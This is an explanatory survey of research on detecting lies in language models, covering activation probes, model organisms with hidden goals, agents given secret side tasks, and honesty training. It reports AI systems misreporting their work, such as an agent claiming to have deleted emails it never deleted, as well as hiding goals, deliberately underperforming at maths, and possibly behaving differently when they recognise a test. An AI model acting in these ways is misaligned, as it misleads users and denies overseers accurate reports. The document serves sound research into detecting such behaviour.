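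Poor labels can also make detectors look worse than they are. According to Cooney and colleagues, Liars' Bench found that earlier detectors performed near chance in many settings. In one of those settings, models may give wrong answers to avoid helping someone cause harm. Another model checked the answer marked as correct in each case and disagreed with it in 34% of the cases labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled as honest. Some apparent lies may therefore have been correct answers that were marked wrong.

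### The same denial from an honest and a dishonest model

The best recent results come from FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organisation. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) collected 163,016 transcripts of 28 kinds, half of them containing a knowing falsehood. Nearly all of these falsehoods contradict something earlier in the conversation or a well-known fact, so the researchers could label them without studying the model that produced them.

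They then tested their probes on falsehoods that can't be identified from the transcript alone. For example, two models might deny in identical words that they secretly promote a certain company, though only one of them has this goal.

After each denial, the researchers added the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and tried both possible answers in turn. They subtracted the probe's score for one answer from its score for the other, which removes the effect of anything in the conversation that changes both scores equally. They also removed the model's reasoning before applying the probe to the activations.

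Seven of the eight organisms in this test were Cooney and colleagues' own. The main probe had an AUROC between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of them. It scored 0.81 and 0.83 on the organisms with beliefs about the user's gender, and 0.63 on the one that underperforms at maths. Its median across all eight was 0.908, compared with 0.75 for the better probes in the earlier study.

The improvement may come from the larger and more varied training set, and from a probe that combines six layers and many tokens instead of reading a single layer. The two tests also differed, because Hollinsworth and colleagues kept only lies that a monitor had recognised from the model's reasoning and honest denials that the monitor had passed. This filtering makes the labels more reliable but removes cases where the model's belief was unclear.

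A much simpler method compares the probability that the model would admit to an untruthful answer with the probability that it would deny giving one. Its median AUROC was 0.913, slightly above the probe's. The model organisms still usually denied their goals, but how likely they were to deny them depended on whether they were lying. An auditor could use this method without training a probe.

The researchers concluded that the probe was probably working correctly despite its failure on maths. They thought that when nobody is asking the organism a maths question, it may not believe that it underperforms at maths. The AUROC rose to 0.93 once the conversation included an example of the behaviour. Cooney and colleagues' 94% result is consistent with this, because it came from conversations in which the model was doing maths.

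This explanation is plausible, and the researchers supported it with a separate tool for describing activations. But it also shows why these tests are hard to interpret. When a detector seems to miss a lie, either the detector failed or the model didn't hold the belief. Researchers who accept the second explanation too readily could excuse almost any failure.

Their own organism steers paying business customers towards a fictional company called Bird Labs, but behaves normally for free users. When it denied this goal to a business customer, the probe caught 94% of the lies at a 2% false-positive rate. When it denied the same goal to a free user, the probe caught only 2%, no more than the share of honest denials it flagged. The researchers suggest that the persona for free users "believes" it has no such goal. An auditor who spoke to the model only as a free user would therefore miss the goal,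 even with a good probe.

### Agents with a hidden task

Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested agents given a secret task alongside their ordinary work. On Qwen3.5-397B, their best probe for the SHADE-Arena test set had an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the strongest monitor that read only the agent's actions. On another test set, BashArena, the figures were 0.980 and 0.976.

These margins are small, but probes cost far less to run than a second large model. The difference was larger at a 1% false-positive rate. A probe adapted from a design by the company Goodfire flagged 25–28 percentage points more of the steps the agent took after beginning the secret task than the monitor did. Performance was still improving when the researchers ran out of training data.

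The agents in these tests had explicit instructions to pursue the hidden task, so the results are good evidence about catching an agent that knows it is doing something its user didn't ask for. They are weaker evidence about catching a human simulator, which has no such task to hide.

### Models that repeat an approved answer

Censored models offer a more natural test, because their developers trained them to avoid certain truths for reasons unrelated to research. When asked the same question about a politically sensitive subject, models developed in China sometimes answer falsely and sometimes truthfully. Hollinsworth and colleagues used 90 such questions, had Claude Haiku 4.5 judge the answers, and kept only those it rated almost certainly false or almost certainly truthful.

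All four types of probe had an AUROC of at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest. Larger Qwen3.5 models gave fewer false answers, but the probes still detected them.

These models' false answers are closer to human simulation than instructed lies are, since training seems to have favoured answers that a particular audience would accept. But the models sometimes tell the truth on the same subject, and people outside China can check the facts. The result also shows that a detector trained on artificial examples can transfer to falsehoods that arose in ordinary development. However, the false answers differ from the truthful ones in content and perhaps in tone, so the probe may have relied on those differences as well as on the model's belief.

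In another experiment, the researchers kept only multiple-choice questions that a model answered the same way ten times out of ten. They then added a hint pointing to a different answer, and the model often switched. The main probe and the model's own probability of admitting that it had followed the hint were both nearly perfect at detecting when it had done so, in Qwen3.5 models with at least 9 billion parameters. For the probe to work, the model had to retain some information about whether it had followed the hint.

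A model might not always retain that information. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) showed models examples in which a star marked the correct option, then put the star beside a wrong one. Some models chose the wrong option and gave a plausible explanation that never mentioned the star. The researchers labelled these explanations as lies but suggest that a model may have no access to the real reason for its choice. It would then be making up an explanation without hiding anything it could confess.

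If a human simulator were asked why it reported that the diamond was safe, it might likewise describe the clear picture on the screen, because that is what a person would say. A detector that looked for concealment would again find none.

### Lies unlike those in training

Hopkins and colleagues created about 200,000 examples in 12 settings, in which models contradicted facts they had stated elsewhere, denied abilities, agreed with mistaken users or misdescribed their reasoning. When GPT-5 checked the initial labels with full information about each case, about 25% changed overall, and 46% changed in one of the settings where models agreed with mistaken users.

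The researchers then trained Gemma 3 models to recognise their own lies, using half of the lie types for training and the rest for testing. The AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types used in training. On the others it reached only 0.70–0.75, barely better than asking the model without this training.

The detectors seem to have learned what each kind of lie looks like. A detector trained on models that denied they could draw pictures with text characters also worked on models that pretended to be bad at chess, since both involve claiming to lack an ability. Detectors trained on factual lies didn't transfer to role-play. Adding more types of lie to the training set didn't help as it had for FAR.AI, but Hopkins and colleagues trained the models themselves rather than probes and used far fewer examples in each run.

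Larger models did well without this training. Qwen3-235B had an AUROC of 0.98–0.99 when the researchers asked it about the lies. Models of all sizes did better when asked whether "the AI in this conversation" had lied than when asked whether they had, possibly because a model playing a character tends to stay in role. A capable model may also recognise many false answers from general knowledge, without examining its own motives.

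The persona test by von Klinski and colleagues also shows how much a detector can depend on its setting. On Llama 3.3 70B, the Did-You-Lie probe's AUROC fell from 0.901 to 0.328 when the true and false answers followed the same character's prompt. The AUROC of a probe trained like the Apollo probe fell from 0.862 to 0.438.

One probe was trained on honest and dishonest answers to identical prompts, so it could not learn to use the prompt as a clue. Its score hardly changed, going from 0.906 to 0.901. But its training data still contained another misleading clue. When the true answer broke a formatting instruction and the false one followed it, the probe scored 0.032, which means it almost always ranked the false answer as more truthful.

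### What an AUROC of 0.979 means in use

Anyone monitoring real agents needs to know how many of a lie detector's warnings will be false. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on everyday tasks involving email, shopping and payments, with added pressures such as broken files or conflicting orders. In one case, Gemini 3.1 Pro ran out of permitted searches and deleted no emails, but reported deleting all the ones the user wanted removed.

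Gemini 3.8 Flash compared each agent's reports with the record of what the agent had seen and done. Among the runs on which it gave a clear verdict, it labelled 24.8% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs deceptive, 1.7% of GPT-6 Astra's, and none of Claude Opus 5's. The label means that a report misled the user and does not require proof of intent.

The researchers then tried to detect false claims with a probe. They couldn't read Gemini's activations, so they replayed its runs through GLM-4.7-Flash and read that model's activations instead. The probe can therefore use information GLM-4.7-Flash extracts from the record, but it can't recover anything Gemini knew that isn't in the record.

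The probe had an AUROC of 0.979 on 37 runs with false claims and 295 without. With a threshold that flagged 1% of neutral turns, it caught only 7 of the 37 runs with false claims (18.9%).

Suppose a company monitors 1,000 honest runs and 10 dishonest ones. The probe catches about two of the dishonest runs. If it also flags 1% of the honest runs, it raises 10 false alarms, so about one warning in six is correct.

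However, the 1% applies to single turns, and a run has 16 turns on average. If false alarms struck turns at random, the share of honest runs with at least one would be

1 − 0.99¹⁶ ≈ 0.149,

or 149 runs in 1,000. The AUROC implies that the real number was much lower in this test, assuming that it compares whole runs. Every honest run above the threshold outranks the 81.1% of dishonest runs below it, and such wrongly ordered pairs can make up at most 1 − 0.979 = 2.1% of all pairs. The share of honest runs flagged is therefore at most

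0.021 / 0.811 ≈ 0.026,

or 26 runs in 1,000. In that case, about one warning in fifteen would be correct. Whichever figure is closer, the company would miss eight of the ten dishonest runs.

A looser threshold catches more dishonest runs. When set to flag 2% of neutral turns, the probe caught 56.8% of the dishonest runs, and by the same reasoning it would flag at most 49 of the 1,000 honest ones. At 5% it caught all 37 dishonest runs, but the AUROC gives no useful upper limit on false alarms at that threshold. With only 37 dishonest runs in the test, these percentages could change considerably in a larger one.

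FAR.AI's result for business customers of Bird Labs looks better by this measure. Catching 94% of lies with a 2% false-positive rate would give about nine correct warnings and 20 false ones for the same 1,000 honest and 10 dishonest cases. But the cases FAR.AI tested were single denials of one known goal, and Hollinsworth and colleagues say that false alarms may be a problem in practice.

False alarms are tolerable when someone can check them, as in the email example, where a person can look in the mailbox. But if the SmartVault's owner receives 20 or 30 warnings and cannot verify any of them, the only safe response is to reject every flagged plan.

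### Training models to admit what they did

Developers can also train a model to be honest instead of trying to catch it lying. In November 2025, Anthropic published a comparison of the two approaches across 32 dishonest model organisms, according to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of November 2025*. The summary *Evaluating Honesty and Lie Detection in AI Models* reports that simple methods worked best. General honesty training raised the rate of honest answers from 27% to 65%. Separately, models classified their own statements with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.88.

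These numbers measure different things, so they don't show which approach is better. After the training, about a third of the answers were still dishonest. Self-classification gave a useful ranking, but an AUROC in this range could still mean many false alarms when lies are rare. Models trained to lie could often recognise their own lies, which suggests that training them to lie had not produced a consistent strategy of deception.

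Training a model to admit one kind of falsehood can also make it more honest about things the training didn't cover. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) describes a method that uses 770 examples to teach models to admit factual errors that their trainers can check. Although the training left out hidden objectives, the trained models also admitted to those a system prompt had given them, and interrogators could identify them almost perfectly.

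In this method's training conversations, the model lies in half of its first answers and then says whether it lied. Chaurasia, Tan and Li report in *Off policy honesty training generalizes better than on* that models trained this way make more factual mistakes on similar questions.

Honesty training can also change a model's answers for reasons other than honesty. In the experiment in *Models don't seem to be dishonest in the way humans are*, some training answers agreed with the truth and others contradicted it. The training changed how models answered questions about Chinese censorship, but the change was the same whether the training answers were true or false. Without this comparison, someone could have mistaken the change for an effect of telling the truth.

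Training a model to confess doesn't obviously help with a human simulator. If such a reporter has never compared its answer with the predictor's knowledge, "I did not lie" may be accurate. It might also learn to confess only to errors that a person could have found, which would produce the same confessions as honesty on questions that people can check.

### Models that recognise a test

All of these measurements rely on models behaving the same way in tests as in use. Smith and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to guess the job of the likely author of various prompts. It often named an AI safety researcher or a machine-learning engineer for prompts from a well-known honesty benchmark, but seldom for prompts from real applications. The question itself may have led the model to look for signs of a test, so the result doesn't show that it does so during an ordinary test.

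If a model suspects it is being tested, a detector's score could be too low or too high. A model that takes a scenario for fiction may say false things without intending to deceive anyone, and a detector that correctly doesn't flag them would be marked wrong. Cooney and colleagues describe a more dangerous possibility, in which a model tells easily detectable lies during the test and saves subtler ones for later, making the detector look better than it is. They knew of no study that had tested for this in lie detection.

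Even without such a strategy, a detector's readings are no longer independent evidence that a model is honest once developers have used the detector to train or select that model.
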